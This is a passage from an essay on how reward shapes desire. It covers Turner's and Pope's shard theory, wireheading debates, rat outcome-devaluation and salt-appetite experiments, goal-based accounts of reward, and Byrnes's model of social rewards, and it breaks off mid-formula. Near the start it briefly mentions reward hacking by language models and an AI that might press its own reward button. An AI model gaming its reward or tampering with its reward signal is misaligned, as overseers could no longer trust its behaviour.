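Turner's argument is also narrower than its title suggests. In 2023 he added a note that it concerns methods that strengthen or weaken a program's tendencies to act, without requiring the program to predict the consequences. People do predict consequences, so Byrnes's account fits them better. In *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner stopped applying one of his arguments to language models, because they learn about reward from text before anyone trains them with it. Experiments such as OpenAI's,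 which make a model choose between its grader and another authority, will have to settle the question for language models. Turner still thinks the argument applies to people, who come to value their friends long before they hear about the brain's reward system.

### Shard theory

Turner and Quintin Pope, another AI researcher, built these ideas into a theory of where human values come from. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, explains that the theory treats values as "shards", which are influences on decisions that rewards create and particular situations activate. If a friend's smile triggers a reward, the brain credits thoughts such as deciding to meet him or tell a joke, and over time these grow into a friendship shard.

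David Udell's *Shard Theory: An Overview* (2022) describes how this could start in a baby whose brain assigns credit very crudely. When the baby happens to get a lollipop into his mouth and the sugar triggers a reward, his brain might strengthen every computation that started in the last 30 seconds. Much of this would be noise, such as a random twitch. In the long run, reaching for bright red discs is strengthened because it reliably leads to sugar, while twitching is not. Crying may also bring an adult with a lollipop, and crying and reaching then join into a longer routine. As the baby's world-model improves, he can pursue lollipops that are out of sight.

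A shard that formed around lollipops therefore makes a person more likely to choose plans that their world-model predicts will end in a lollipop. A plan to put a wire in their brain doesn't lead to a lollipop, so the shard would make them less likely to choose it, even if they knew exactly what the wire would do.

Because situations activate shards, the theory predicts that people's values influence them most in situations like those in which they were rewarded. Turner says he is more inclined to make plans with friends when he is already with them. He and Pope give the same explanation for why people would ruin their shoes to save a child drowning in front of them but give less to save one far away. However, people also long for absent friends, which this principle alone doesn't predict.

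Udell presents shard theory as a claim about reinforcement learners in general, including people. On the podcast AXRP in 2023, Pope argued for grouping them together because both brains and language models learn most of what they know by predicting what comes next, and a smaller amount of learning from reward then steers this knowledge. This resemblance is quite general, so two systems could share it and still assign credit differently.

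The theory also assumes that most of the cortex starts out without detailed wiring, so genes can supply simple rewards but not finished values. But new mothers in many species groom their young immediately, before any reward could have taught them to, so at least some motives must arise another way. ErisApprentice (2024), in *Shard Theory*, adds that the theory's emphasis on context resembles conditioning but leaves out the brain's top-down influences, and that these may make learned values less tied to particular situations. Udell acknowledges that the theory also doesn't explain why people get better with age at learning from their mistakes, sometimes long after the event, since a crude built-in method of assigning credit shouldn't improve with wisdom. He wrote that the theory as a whole would probably not work out.

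### What happens after someone tries the shortcut

The AI researcher Leo Gao accepts Turner's main claim but thinks it gives less protection against wireheading than Turner suggests. He points out that a learner can wirehead without wanting reward. It might want a certain number in a computer's memory to be large, or an electrode to stay switched on. Like a desire for pizza, these are desires about things in the world. If acting on one of them produces a lot of reward, learning will strengthen it, whatever the learner was thinking about beforehand.

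Gao argues that human reward circuitry is too simple to discover this shortcut by itself. A woman may know that an electrode would produce enormous reward, but her reward circuitry can't respond to the idea until the electrode is in place. Once it is, the reward rewires the rest of her brain so that she wants to keep it. This reward corresponds to the unexpected reward of 3 in the candy example, and the credit for it goes to the electrode.

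Turner replies that an intelligent learner can foresee this. The robot that cares about rubbish can work out that pressing its own button would turn it into a robot that presses buttons, and that less rubbish would then reach the bin, so it leaves the button alone. Udell similarly argues that most people avoid heroin, despite knowing how rewarding it is, because they expect a heroin user's desires to crowd out their current ones. Gao largely agrees that people protect themselves this way, by keeping some rewards out of reach, and he attributes addiction to a failure to foresee the effect.

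So the disagreement is mostly about how often foresight comes in time. Foresight requires a learner that already cares about something, understands what the reward would do to it, and hasn't yet tried the shortcut by accident. A baby doesn't reliably meet any of these conditions, and Turner himself advises keeping the button away from a young AI system, and cocaine away from a baby, until they can understand the consequences. Adults can also foresee the danger and still take the drug, if at that moment they want to avoid it less than they want to satisfy their curiosity or please their friends.

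The woman has an easier decision, because taking the pill in her story clearly means losing the friend. She can refuse it without knowing anything about credit assignment. The pill in Hindriks and Douven's survey had no such obvious drawback, so anyone who wanted to protect their present desires would have had to ask how years of manufactured reward might affect those desires.

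## How animals learn what an outcome is worth by experiencing it

Once the brain has credited something with a reward, the value it learned can go out of date. Food matters less after a large meal, and a favourite dish can become disgusting after an illness. The temporal-difference rule corrects such values only through disappointing results, but people can often adjust faster. Since the early 1980s, psychologists have studied how far rats can make similar adjustments.

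### Habits and goals

A rat may press a lever for food out of habit. The sight of the lever then triggers the movement because of value stored from past rewards, and the rat need not have the food in mind. If the pressing is instead goal-directed, the rat represents the food and the fact that pressing produces it, and it presses only as much as it currently wants the food. Habitual and goal-directed pressing look the same while the rat is hungry and the food keeps coming.

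An outcome-devaluation test can distinguish habits from goal-directed actions. The experimenter trains a rat to press a lever for a particular food, then gives the rat an aversion to that food away from the lever, for example by making it ill after it eats. She then returns the rat to the lever and counts its presses without giving any food. If food arrived, even a rat acting only from habit could learn that pressing now leads to something nasty. Without food, a rat can press less only by combining what it knows about the lever with what it has since learned about the food.

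*Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes such a test, which Anthony Dickinson and C. D. Adams reported in 1981. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar pellets. Some were then injected several times with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, just after eating pellets. Others received the pellets and the injections at separate times. The first group later pressed less than the second, so they must have been taking the pellets into account.

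Rats can also keep track of which action produces which food. Dickinson and Balleine (2010), in *Pleasures of the Brain*, describe hungry rats that pressed a lever for a salty starch solution and pulled a chain for a sour one, or the reverse. After drinking their fill of one solution, the rats did less of the action that had produced it.

With enough practice, a goal-directed action can turn into a habit. Adams found in 1982 that rats with extended training kept pressing a lever at the same rate after he devalued the food it produced. In 2003, Etienne Coutureau and Simon Killcross temporarily switched off a small part of the frontal cortex in overtrained rats, and the rats became sensitive to the food's value again. So these rats had still known that pressing the lever produced the food, even while they were pressing out of habit.

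### Tasting it again

Dickinson's experience on holiday in Palermo suggested that a goal can also have an outdated value. He ate his first watermelon at a market, and that evening drank too much red wine and was very sick. A couple of days later he was thirsty and went back to the market for more watermelon. He felt briefly nauseous when he saw the slices but dismissed the feeling, then found the fruit disgusting when he tasted it. The illness had turned him against the watermelon instead of the wine, probably because people form aversions to new flavours more easily than to familiar ones. But he kept wanting watermelon until he tasted it again.

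In 1991, Dickinson and Balleine reproduced this in rats. Thirsty rats learned in one session to press a lever for sugar water, which they had never tasted before. An injection then made them mildly ill. In a later test without sugar water, the illness made no difference to how much they pressed. When pressing produced sugar water again, they tasted it and immediately stopped. Another group tasted the sugar water in a separate cage between the illness and the test, and these rats rarely pressed the lever.

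Dickinson and Balleine call this incentive learning, which means learning how much a goal is worth by experiencing it. It makes the devaluation test harder to interpret, because a rat that keeps pressing for spoiled food isn't necessarily acting out of habit. If it stops after tasting the food again, it was pursuing the food based on an outdated value. If it still keeps pressing, as overtrained rats do, it is probably acting out of habit.

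Rats also have to learn what food is worth when they are full. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues trained hungry rats to press a lever for pellets and then fed them more before the test. The extra feeding did not detectably change their pressing unless they had already eaten the pellets while well fed.

Byrnes describes the same effect for thirst in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*. Rats learned while hungry that a lever produced sugar water and a chain produced food pellets. When they were thirsty instead, they did not favour the lever unless they had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty. When the sugar water was more dilute, rats favoured the lever even without this experience. The dilute sugar water may have tasted enough like plain water, which they had drunk when thirsty all their lives.

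However, Robert Rescorla reported in 1992 and 1994 that rats could cut back on an action after illness had devalued its outcome, even without tasting the outcome again. Balleine and colleagues suspected that this depended on how close the action was to the reward. In their own earlier studies, rats had to push open a panel after pressing the lever, but Rescorla's rats could reach the food directly.

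To test this, they taught 16 thirsty rats to pull a chain and then press a lever, with half the rats learning the reverse order. The rats first worked for water and then, for a single half-hour session, for sugar water, after which they all received lithium chloride. The next day, with the chain and lever removed, eight rats got 30 small servings of sugar water and the other eight got plain water.

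In the test, neither group performed the second action much. The rats that had tasted the sugar water again also performed the first action less than the others, although the two groups had performed it at similar rates in training, 4.6 and 4.3 times a minute. So the illness was enough to reduce the action just before the drink, but the rats had to taste the sugar water again before they cut back on the earlier action. One explanation is that the last lever or chain also acts as a cue for the drink, and that a cue can lose its appeal without retasting.

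### What pleasure might be for

Dickinson and Balleine explain these results by proposing that two systems control behaviour. One consists of reflexes and habits, such as gaping at a bitter taste, and responds directly to the body's needs but can't plan. The other consists of beliefs about the results of actions and the values assigned to those results. It can plan a walk to a market for watermelon, but it has no direct information about whether the body needs the fruit or will reject it.

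In their hedonic interface theory, conscious feelings connect the two systems. When a thirsty rat drinks sugar water, it perceives the drink and feels pleasure at the same time, which raises the drink's value as a goal. If the drink makes it feel sick, the value falls. The rat can later act on this value without feeling anything.

Dickinson and Balleine tested this with ondansetron, a drug that reduces nausea. Some rats were on the drug when they tasted the sugar water again, and they later pressed the lever more than rats that had tasted it again without the drug. Giving rats the drug only during the lever test didn't affect their pressing. Nausea therefore seems to matter when the rat revises the value of the sugar water, but not when it acts on that value. In another experiment, well-fed rats ate a food after an injection of midazolam, which increases their liking reactions, and later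 worked harder for that food.

These experiments don't show that the rats consciously felt anything. Dickinson and Balleine accept that evolution could have connected the two systems with an unconscious sensor, much as a pressure gauge feeds readings to a factory's computer. An unconscious reaction to the taste could explain the drug results just as well.

If the theory is right, the rat wants the sugar water itself, and its feelings adjust how much it wants the drink. Garson therefore takes the theory as support for reinforcement hedonism, but concedes the philosopher Chandra Sripada's point that inferential hedonism also fits the results. An inferential hedonist could say that the rat wants pleasure and believes sugar water will provide it, and that tasting the drink again corrects this belief.

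The drug results don't settle the question. A rat that tastes the sugar water under ondansetron doesn't learn that it has become unpleasant, so it has no reason to change its belief. A rat given the drug only during the lever test can't know that the drug would prevent the nausea. A person could know this, so a person would be a better test subject. If Dickinson wanted only pleasure, a drug he trusted to make watermelon delicious again should have restored his desire for it at once. If he valued watermelon itself, he might have stayed uninterested until he tasted it.

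The theory also gives pleasure a smaller role than reinforcement hedonism does, because Dickinson and Balleine allow considerations other than pleasure to affect a goal's value. This would explain how someone can lose interest in a banknote withdrawn from circulation without first trying to spend it.

### Wanting salt before it has tasted good

In all these experiments, the animal seems to need a good or bad experience before it can revise a goal's value. But in the 1980s the psychologist Frederick Toates suggested that the appeal of a cue also depends directly on the body's current state. According to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, he based this on how the body's needs change the pleasantness of things. Food is more pleasant to a hungry person, for example, and even seawater can taste good to someone who lacks sodium.

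*Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013) tested whether a need could make rats want something they had only ever found disgusting. The experiment used salt because laboratory rats get plenty of it in their food and almost never experience a serious shortage.

Twelve rats learned that when a metal lever came out of the wall with a particular sound, a tube squirted a solution about three times as salty as seawater into their mouths. A second lever, on the opposite wall, was followed by sugar water, and a third was followed by nothing. The rats didn't have to press any of them. They quickly learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever and to turn away from the salt lever, with some pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

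After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the body's signals of sodium shortage. The next day, they presented the levers without any salt or sugar. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats rushed over, sniffed and nibbled it within seconds, and pushed it down more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. They treated the sugar lever as before and still ignored the third lever, so the drugs hadn't simply made them more active or more interested in levers in general.

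The rats tasted the salt again only after this. They now showed 40 times as many liking reactions to it as on any previous day. That night, they drank an average of 20.7 millilitres of a weaker salt solution, compared with 2.7 normally. When their sodium had returned to normal several days later, the salt lever lost much of its appeal, even though the rats hadn't tasted the very salty solution in the meantime.

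A temporal-difference learner would not have behaved like this, because every previous appearance of the lever had led to something bad. Robinson and Berridge explain the change with a formula that combines what the animal has learned with its present state:

value of cue = remembered reward + log κ + discounted value of what follows

Here κ (kappa) represents the current state of the body and brain. When this state is the same as in training, κ is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the learned value doesn't change. Suppose the remembered reward is −2 and nothing of value follows. If a shortage of salt raises κ to 150, its natural logarithm is about 5, so the cue's value immediately rises to about 3. A temporal-difference learner would keep the value at −2 until it had tasted the salt at least once.

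The increase in κ has to apply only to salt. If κ were 150 for every cue, the third lever's value would have risen from 0 to 5, and the rats would have rushed to it too. Robinson and Berridge conclude that the salt lever reminded the rats of the taste of salt, and that their brains valued this remembered taste according to how much the rats needed salt at the time.

The brain mechanism is less clear. Robinson and Berridge found signs of greatly increased activity in the nucleus accumbens when rats both lacked salt and saw the lever. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that dopamine neurons' response to salt depends on the animal's sodium balance. But blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens did not affect salt appetite, so the desire for salt may not depend on dopamine there.

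The experiment is a problem for inferential hedonism because the rats had no experience from which to learn that such strong salt would taste good. A hedonist could suggest that they were born expecting this, much as Stich suggested that parents might have an inborn assumption about helping. A hedonist could also suggest that the lever itself might have become pleasant. More than 80% of the rats made liking reactions to the lever, but they did so near the end of its appearance, when they had already approached it. Reinforcement hedonism fits the results more easily, since it allows some desires to be inborn.

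### When experience has to come first

Robinson and Berridge's salt experiment measured how rats reacted to a cue just before the salt arrived, while Dickinson and Balleine's sugar-water experiments measured how hard rats worked for a drink that was still some way off. *Motivational control of goal directed action* proposes that bodily needs directly change the effect of cues, but that an animal must experience an outcome in a given bodily state to learn its value as a goal. Robinson and Berridge mention earlier studies in which rats newly short of salt didn't work for it until they had tasted it again.

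A 1983 experiment by Dickinson and a colleague shows how easily these two effects can look alike. In Byrnes's simplified description, one group of rats pressed a lever for salt water and got plain water for free, while the other pressed for plain water and got salt water for free. The experimenters then made both groups crave salt and disconnected the lever. Both groups pressed more than they otherwise would have, but equally often. If they had been pressing to get salt, the first group should have pressed more. Byrnes thinks that being in the cage reminded both groups of salt and excited them, and that pressing the lever was an obvious thing to do.

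Byrnes explains the difference between the salt and sugar-water experiments mainly by timing. He proposes that the brain makes separate predictions about events such as tasting salt or feeling sick, and that inborn circuits weigh these predictions against the body's current needs. But the predictions reach only a few seconds ahead. The salt lever was out for eight seconds and the salt came as soon as the lever retracted, whereas the rats working for sugar water had to press a lever, walk over to the drink and open a flap. For later outcomes, the brain relies on a general estimate of value, which it has to learn from experience. This would also explain why Dickinson felt sick when he saw the watermelon but not when he set out to find it.

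This explanation fits the finding by Balleine and colleagues that illness alone reduced only the last action before the drink. Byrnes also considers the possibility that the rats had occasionally been slightly short of salt and had learned from their ordinary food that salt tastes better then. He thinks this is less likely but worth checking.

The woman's desire to see her friend is probably more like the rats' desire for sugar water. Evolution could build in a link between a shortage of sodium and the taste of salt, but not between a need and one particular man. If his company had become unpleasant while he was abroad, she might still cross a continent to see him and only then discover that she no longer enjoyed being with him. Whether she would then stop wanting to see him depends on how much she still values him for the pleasure of his company.

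## Whether acquired goals become rewards in their own right

The rats in these experiments worked for sugar, water and salt, which can reward a rat without any training. People also work for things they have no inborn drive to seek. Suppose a mathematician has spent ten years trying to prove the Goldbach conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. He can't have learned from experience how good it is to prove it, because he has never done so. He took up the problem as a student to impress a teacher who died long ago, but he still works on it most weekends.

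### Means that become ends

*The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (Allport, 1937) argued that something people first do as a means can become an end in itself. Many psychologists of the time traced all adult motives to a few inborn ones. William McDougall, for instance, derived a collector's enthusiasm for bric-a-brac from the parental instinct. Allport accepted that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but thought they could then continue without them, as a tree no longer feeds on its seed.

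In his examples, a sailor goes to sea to earn a living and still longs for the sea years later, when he is a wealthy banker. A student takes a course because it meets at a convenient hour and stays absorbed in the subject for life. A young mother at first looks after an unwanted baby only because she fears the law and the neighbours. She comes to love the child, and sticks by him even when he grows up to be a criminal who drains her savings.

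In these examples the original reward has gone, but another may have taken its place. The banker may miss the excitement of the sea, which he would have enjoyed even without a wage. Allport's animal evidence may show only habit. He cited rats that learned a task while hungry and often performed it when full, and rats that kept taking a long path to food after learning a shorter one. The mathematician drops a method when it fails and looks for another, so he isn't acting from habit.

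Rigoli (2026), in *On the origin of the reward function*, describes a better test, which Parkinson and colleagues published in 2005. They repeatedly showed rats a visual cue before giving them sugar water, then paired the sugar water with a drug that made the rats ill. The rats then got a lever for the first time, which turned on the cue but delivered no sugar water. They pressed it anyway. They had no habit of pressing it, and if they had wanted the cue only as a sign of sugar water, they should not have worked for it. This reasoning assumes that the rats had already found out that sugar water now disgusted them, since Dickinson's rats kept working for a drink that had been paired with illness until they tasted it again.

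A thing's value may depend less on the original reward when more learned steps separate the two. In a 1980 experiment by Robert Rescorla, animals learned that a visual cue predicted food, and then that a tone predicted the cue. After he devalued the food, they stopped responding to the visual cue but still responded to the tone.

So a means can probably become an end, at least temporarily in rats. Rigoli notes that extinction affects these acquired attractions too. The banker's longing could survive because he rarely goes to sea, but the mathematician returns to his problem every week, which should give extinction more opportunity to weaken his interest. It is also unclear how a process studied with lights and tones could produce an abstract goal. Rigoli speculates that someone who wins approval for attending religious services, wearing traditional clothes and obeying their parents might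 infer that these all involve "respecting tradition", and then pursue that in new situations.

### Inborn rewards

De Font-Reaulx compares three accounts of what serves as reward in people. According to the innate account, only inborn signals serve as reward, such as the brain's responses to food, sex and injury. Everything else gets learned value from these signals through the temporal-difference rule. On this account, the brain has a single, stable teaching signal. The account also easily explains why people want money.

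The account is most plausible with a longer list of inborn rewards. Rigoli points to evidence that very young children seek out novelty and surprise, and that in every culture studied they try to bond and collaborate with adults. *A goal-centric outlook on learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2023) notes that monkeys will spend long periods on complex puzzles without any outside reward, and that people tend to choose tasks on which they are improving and avoid those that are too easy or impossible. If progress is rewarding from birth, the mathematician gets a little reward whenever he understands something new. *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning* (Molinaro, Colas and colleagues, 2024) suggests that progress can be rewarding even before it shows in a person's performance, which would help explain how he gets through years without results.

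De Font-Reaulx objects that the innate account makes science and love mere means. This objection applies only if people aim at the reward signals, not if the signals merely teach them. The account has more trouble explaining why the mathematician wants this particular proof. Someone whose only reward was understanding should move to another problem when he gets stuck. Many mathematicians do, but some stay with a problem for several years without success, even though other problems would offer them more progress and probably more praise.

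### Goals as rewards

On the goal-based account, reaching an adopted goal is itself a reward. Juechems and Summerfield (2019), in *Where does value come from?*, start from the fact that nothing in nature keeps score. A video game gives a learning program points, but an animal gets only sensations, such as the taste of an apple, and its brain has to work out what they are worth. They propose that the brain does this by comparing its present state with a desired one, called a setpoint. Bodies have inborn setpoints for water and warmth, and people acquire others through learning, such as financial stability or becoming a lawyer. Reward is then progress towards the setpoints:

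reward = distance from the goals before − distance from the goals after

Suppose the mathematician is 8 steps short of his proof and 6 evenings short of the time he wants with his friends. In a simple version of the model, the two shortfalls combine like the shorter sides of a right-angled triangle, so his distance from his goals is √(8² + 6²), or 10. Two more steps of the proof would cut this distance to about 8.5, a reward of 1.5, while two evenings with his friends would cut it to about 8.9, a reward of 1.1. He therefore works on the proof for now, and his progress rewards him even if the proof leads to nothing else.

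Juechems and colleagues tested part of this question with a game in which people stocked a virtual zoo. Pay depended on whichever animal the zoo had fewer of, so 2 lions and 6 elephants earned the same as 2 of each. Players gave about equal weight to the number of animals on offer and to which animal they had fewer of. Activity in one part of the prefrontal cortex tracked how far each choice evened up the numbers, regardless of how many animals the zoo held. The experiment shows that brains can track progress towards a goal, but because players earned money by keeping the numbers even, it doesn't show whether they valued the goal beyond the money. Juechems and Summerfield also cite New York taxi drivers, who tended to go home once they had earned a fixed amount, even when customers were plentiful.

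If adopting something as a goal is enough to make it rewarding, this should be true even of an arbitrary pattern. McDougle and colleagues tested this in 2022 by having people learn which choices were correct, using either points or fractal images (intricate abstract patterns) as feedback. The experimenters had only just told participants which image to treat as the goal. Molinaro and Collins report in *Human hacks and bugs in the recruitment of reward systems* that brain regions involved in dopamine signalling responded similarly to points and to goal images. The response to the images was more reliable when the prefrontal cortex had been more active as people took in the goal. However, people learned less well from the images, and in one part of the striatum the prediction-error signal for the images did not reach statistical significance.

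Molinaro and Collins ran two similar experiments online, without brain scans. Students had to learn which of three keys went with each of six pictures, and saw each picture 13 or 14 times. In some blocks, the right key produced "+1" and a wrong key "+0". In others, the right key produced the goal image and a wrong key produced a different image.

| Experiment | Students | Goal image | Correct with points | Correct with goal images |
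|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | New on every trial | 79% | 65% |
| 2 | 93 | The same throughout | 79% | 76% |

Guessing would have given 33%, so the students learned from the images. In the second experiment, they had no preference between the two images at the start, but by the end they liked the goal image 0.65 points more on a five-point scale. They still found points slightly more rewarding, with an average rating of 3.60 against 3.41.

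Stored value alone can't easily explain the learning in the first experiment, because a new image has no history of reward. But the image also showed that the key was right, just as the word "Correct" would, and a student could use that information without caring about the image. Rigoli raises a similar doubt about instructed goals in general, since people may pursue them only to feel capable, avoid boredom or please the experimenter. The increase in liking is better evidence that the image itself gained value. By then, however, a typical student had seen it follow a correct answer well over a hundred times, so ordinary learning from success could also have caused the increase.

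Adopted goals don't seem to replace other kinds of reward. In *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates*, Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav (2019) asked people to pick the best option in some choices and the worst in others. People's choices and brain activity were better explained by how well an option fitted the task than by how rewarding it was. The researchers also found separate brain signals of expected reward, so the task had not simply redefined what was rewarding. Juechems and Summerfield accept that people do some things purely because they like them, such as eating more dessert when full.

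People can become attached to a goal very quickly. *The adaptive value of stubborn goals* (Holton, Niv and O'Reilly, 2025) describes an experiment in which adults and children chose between two goals and learned the costs either before or after choosing. Those who learned the costs afterwards tended to stick with their choice, although they hadn't yet put any time or money into it. Holton and colleagues suggest that chosen goals generate their own reward signals. They borrow an example from the philosopher Henry Sidgwick, in which people may join a game of football for the exercise or the company but want to win once it starts. A player who is trying to score can work out what to do next more easily than one who is trying to be healthy.

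This would explain why the mathematician keeps working on his problem. But Holton and colleagues also give reasons for persistence that don't involve reward. Sticking to a goal saves the effort of reconsidering it, and people pursuing one goal notice less about the alternatives. The mathematician might carry on partly because he has stopped looking at other problems.

### Where adopted goals come from

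If reward is progress towards a goal, reward can't explain why anyone adopted the goal. De Font-Reaulx calls this a regress. People seem to learn new ultimate goals, but learning needs a target, and on the goal-based account only an ultimate goal can provide one.

Juechems and Summerfield admit that their argument becomes circular here and that they don't know how people form goals. They suggest that basic needs lead to simple goals, which lead to more complex ones. They also suggest that some goals come from friends and advertisers, and that the process is partly arbitrary. In their 2023 paper, Molinaro and Collins also concede the circularity, but think it may reflect how people work. Reaching a goal brings reward, which makes a person more likely to choose similar goals later. This could explain how someone who enjoyed solving one problem about primes develops a lifelong interest in primes,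 but not why he tried that first problem.

Inborn rewards could start the process. *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* (2014) proposes that people weigh costs and benefits while choosing a goal, but are driven mainly by progress towards it once they have committed. On this view, curiosity and a teacher's praise might have led the mathematician to choose his problem, and commitment would have made each later step rewarding. This is probably the most defensible form of the goal-based account, though it adds to the innate account rather than replacing it. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) gives goals a more basic role. It proposes that a learner's picture of the world and its sense of what is desirable both emerge from its goal, which would make the origin of that goal even more important.

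### Reward signals as evidence

De Font-Reaulx avoids the regress by giving everyone the same permanent target, a hidden quantity that he calls basic value. The mind estimates basic value from reward signals, a process he compares to sight. Reasoning can also change the estimate. His example is someone who wants a doughnut, reads that it contains 600 calories, and wants it less. Similarly, the mathematician could come to value a proof by thinking about it, without having been rewarded for it before.

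The temporal-difference rule can still reach the right values if, for each step from one situation to another, the average signal equals the basic value of that step. For example, if a walk has a basic value of 4 and produces signals of 2, 6, 3 and 5 on different days, the signals average 4, so with enough walks the estimate settles around 4. The mathematical result also assumes that the learner keeps a separate estimate for every situation.

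Suppose a doughnut has a basic value of 1, but its sugar always produces a signal of 5. The brain's estimate of the doughnut's value settles at 5, and eating more doughnuts doesn't correct it. Reading the label helps only if the person already has some reason to think that calories matter. People can check what they see by touching it, but it is less clear how they could check a reward signal, except against other reward signals or assumptions that evolution built in. If all of these have the same bias, reflection won't remove it.

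It is also hard to say what the mind is estimating. De Font-Reaulx defines basic value as the quantity that regulates motivation in proportion to its size, and says it need not correspond to anything in the world. He imagines Kurt, who tries to maximise holiness, and whose actions we can all explain even if nothing is holy. That seems right, but learning can converge on the correct value only if there is one. If nothing is holy, it is unclear what would make Kurt's signals right on average. The claim that sugar misleads people also needs a standard, such as health, and the definition doesn't explain why the brain would estimate health rather than sweetness.

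The evidence account avoids turning science into a means to inborn rewards. De Font-Reaulx goes further and concludes that nothing has purely ultimate or purely instrumental value, because every motive tracks the same quantity. The mathematician wants the proof because he represents it as valuable, rather than to get something else. But if his mind compares everything on a single scale, he should give up the proof for anything that scores higher.

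### A reward known to be fake

Suppose someone offers the mathematician a brain implant that will trigger the same reward signal as a finished proof. He knows it won't help prove the conjecture. The innate account has two rows in the table because its prediction depends on whether he aims at the signal or only learns from it.

| Account | Before he tries the implant | After he has used it many times |
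|---|---|---|
| Innate, with the signal as his target | He wants it as much as the proof | He still wants it |
| Innate, with the signal only as a teacher | He feels little attraction to it | He wants it more and more |
| Goal-based | He doesn't want it, because the conjecture would remain unproved | He still doesn't want it, unless he adopts a new goal |
| Evidence | He doesn't want it, because the signal would be misleading | He still doesn't want it, if he can discount the signal |

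Many people refuse the experience machine, which is evidence against the first row. The other rows are all consistent with him refusing at first and differ mainly in what happens later. The goal-based prediction also depends on what his goal is. If he wants the conjecture proved, the implant is useless, but if he wants to feel the triumph of proving something, it may give him that.

The evidence account's prediction depends on how well people can discount a signal they know to be fake. In a well-known optical illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal even to someone who has measured them. De Font-Reaulx claims only that a rational agent would not seek out misleading evidence, and real people may not meet that standard. Many people still enjoy diet drinks even though they know the sweetness brings no calories. He could reply that sweetness has some basic value of its own, but if he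 can say this about any fake reward that people keep choosing, the account becomes very hard to test.

### Desire as treating something as a reward

These accounts explain reward but don't yet explain desire. The philosopher Timothy Schroeder, who argued against Morillo's view that people ultimately desire a reward event inside them, connects the two in his book *Three Faces of Desire*. According to Metapsychology's *Three Faces of Desire*, he rejects the two dominant theories of desire, the standard and the hedonic, and offers one based on reward. In his view, to desire something is for the brain to treat its representation of that thing as a reward, using it to drive learning. The mathematician desires a proof if his brain treats the idea of the conjecture being proved in this way. The desire is about the proof because that is what the idea represents, so Schroeder can accept that dopamine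 drives the learning without concluding that anyone wants dopamine.

Schroeder argues partly from the ordinary use of the word "reward", in which to reward people is to give them something they desire. If the science of reinforcement learning reveals what reward is, it should therefore also reveal what desire is. A review of Schroeder's *Three Faces of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews questions whether the ordinary and scientific senses match. Ordinarily, a reward is something a person deserves or has knowingly worked for, and it changes what she does because she expects to earn another. A rat can learn from a burst of dopamine without any of this. The objection weakens the argument from ordinary usage, but Schroeder's theory could still be correct if it explains desires better than its rivals do.

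The theory has the odd consequence that if a student's brain treats the goal image in the fractal experiments as a reward, she desires that image for a few seconds, even though she may care only about getting the answer right.

Desires that disappoint when satisfied are a bigger problem. *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober, 2024) discusses a version of the theory that Schroeder published with the philosopher Nomy Arpaly in 2014, on which people desire something if their reward system treats it as a reward when they get it. Dickinson went back to the market for watermelon and found it disgusting. If his reward system no longer treated the fruit as a reward, this version implies that he didn't desire it, even though he had gone there to get it. Pober proposes instead that to desire something is for the reward system to predict that it will be rewarding, so Dickinson desired the watermelon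 until he tasted it. The mathematician can also have wanted his proof for ten years, even if he feels nothing when he finishes it. But a train ticket can lead the brain to predict reward too, so Pober would need something more than prediction to distinguish wanting the proof for its own sake from wanting it for what it might bring.

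## Social rewards that depend on what other people feel and think

Suppose the woman reads a message from her friend abroad saying that his operation went well. She is delighted, although all she has done is read a few words. According to the temporal-difference rule, the news could please her because it predicts more good evenings together. Byrnes's explanation is more direct. He thinks believing her friend is well is itself an innate reward. Sugar triggers the reward signal by touching the tongue, but in his view some innate rewards respond to what a person is thinking about.

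### A part that learns and a part that issues rewards

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, starts with almost no knowledge and builds a world-model over a lifetime. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is largely hardwired. It produces innate rewards, such as those for eating when hungry, and innate punishments, such as pain.

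This division makes social rewards hard to explain. Genes can build a circuit that detects sweetness, but they can't specify which neurons will represent a particular friend or the fact that his operation went well. The steering subsystem must somehow respond to such thoughts without a built-in way to identify what they are about.

Reactions to spiders illustrate Byrnes's solution. The brainstem has a crude innate detector for skittering things, which makes a person jumpy when one appears. A small group of neurons in the learning subsystem, which Byrnes calls a short-term predictor, learns which patterns of thought come just before this reaction. Its output can then set off the reaction by itself. A person becomes jumpy on hearing that there is a spider behind her because the predictor has reduced a complicated thought to a simple signal that the brainstem can use.

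The predictor has to act before the reward signal. Suppose that seeing a spider brings a woman a reward of −1, and that the thought of a spider hidden behind the sofa starts with the same value because the two thoughts are alike. If only the sight brings punishment, the temporal-difference rule will correct the value of the thought. With a learning rate of 0.5, that value moves from −1 to −0.5, then to −0.25, and she soon feels fine as long as she doesn't look at the spider. If the thought also brings a reward of −1, there is no error to learn from and she stays wary. The predictor might also unlearn the link between the thought and the punishment, so Byrnes supposes that it learns only while she is attending to what she sees, and not while she is imagining things.

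### Sympathy and approval

The steering subsystem needs an estimate of another person's feelings before it can respond to them. Byrnes suggests that innate detectors for faces, voices and ways of moving signal that a person is present, and that predictors extend this signal to people one is only thinking about. The signal turns the woman's attention away from her own body for a fraction of a second, so any thoughts in her cortex about feelings during that time are about her friend. A predictor that has learned from her own pleasure and pain uses these thoughts to estimate how he feels.

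Two other quantities determine what this does to her. One records whether her brain treats him as a friend or an enemy, and the other is a burst of arousal that reflects how much is at stake in dealing with him. In simplified form:

reward = friend or enemy (+1 or −1) × importance × apparent feeling

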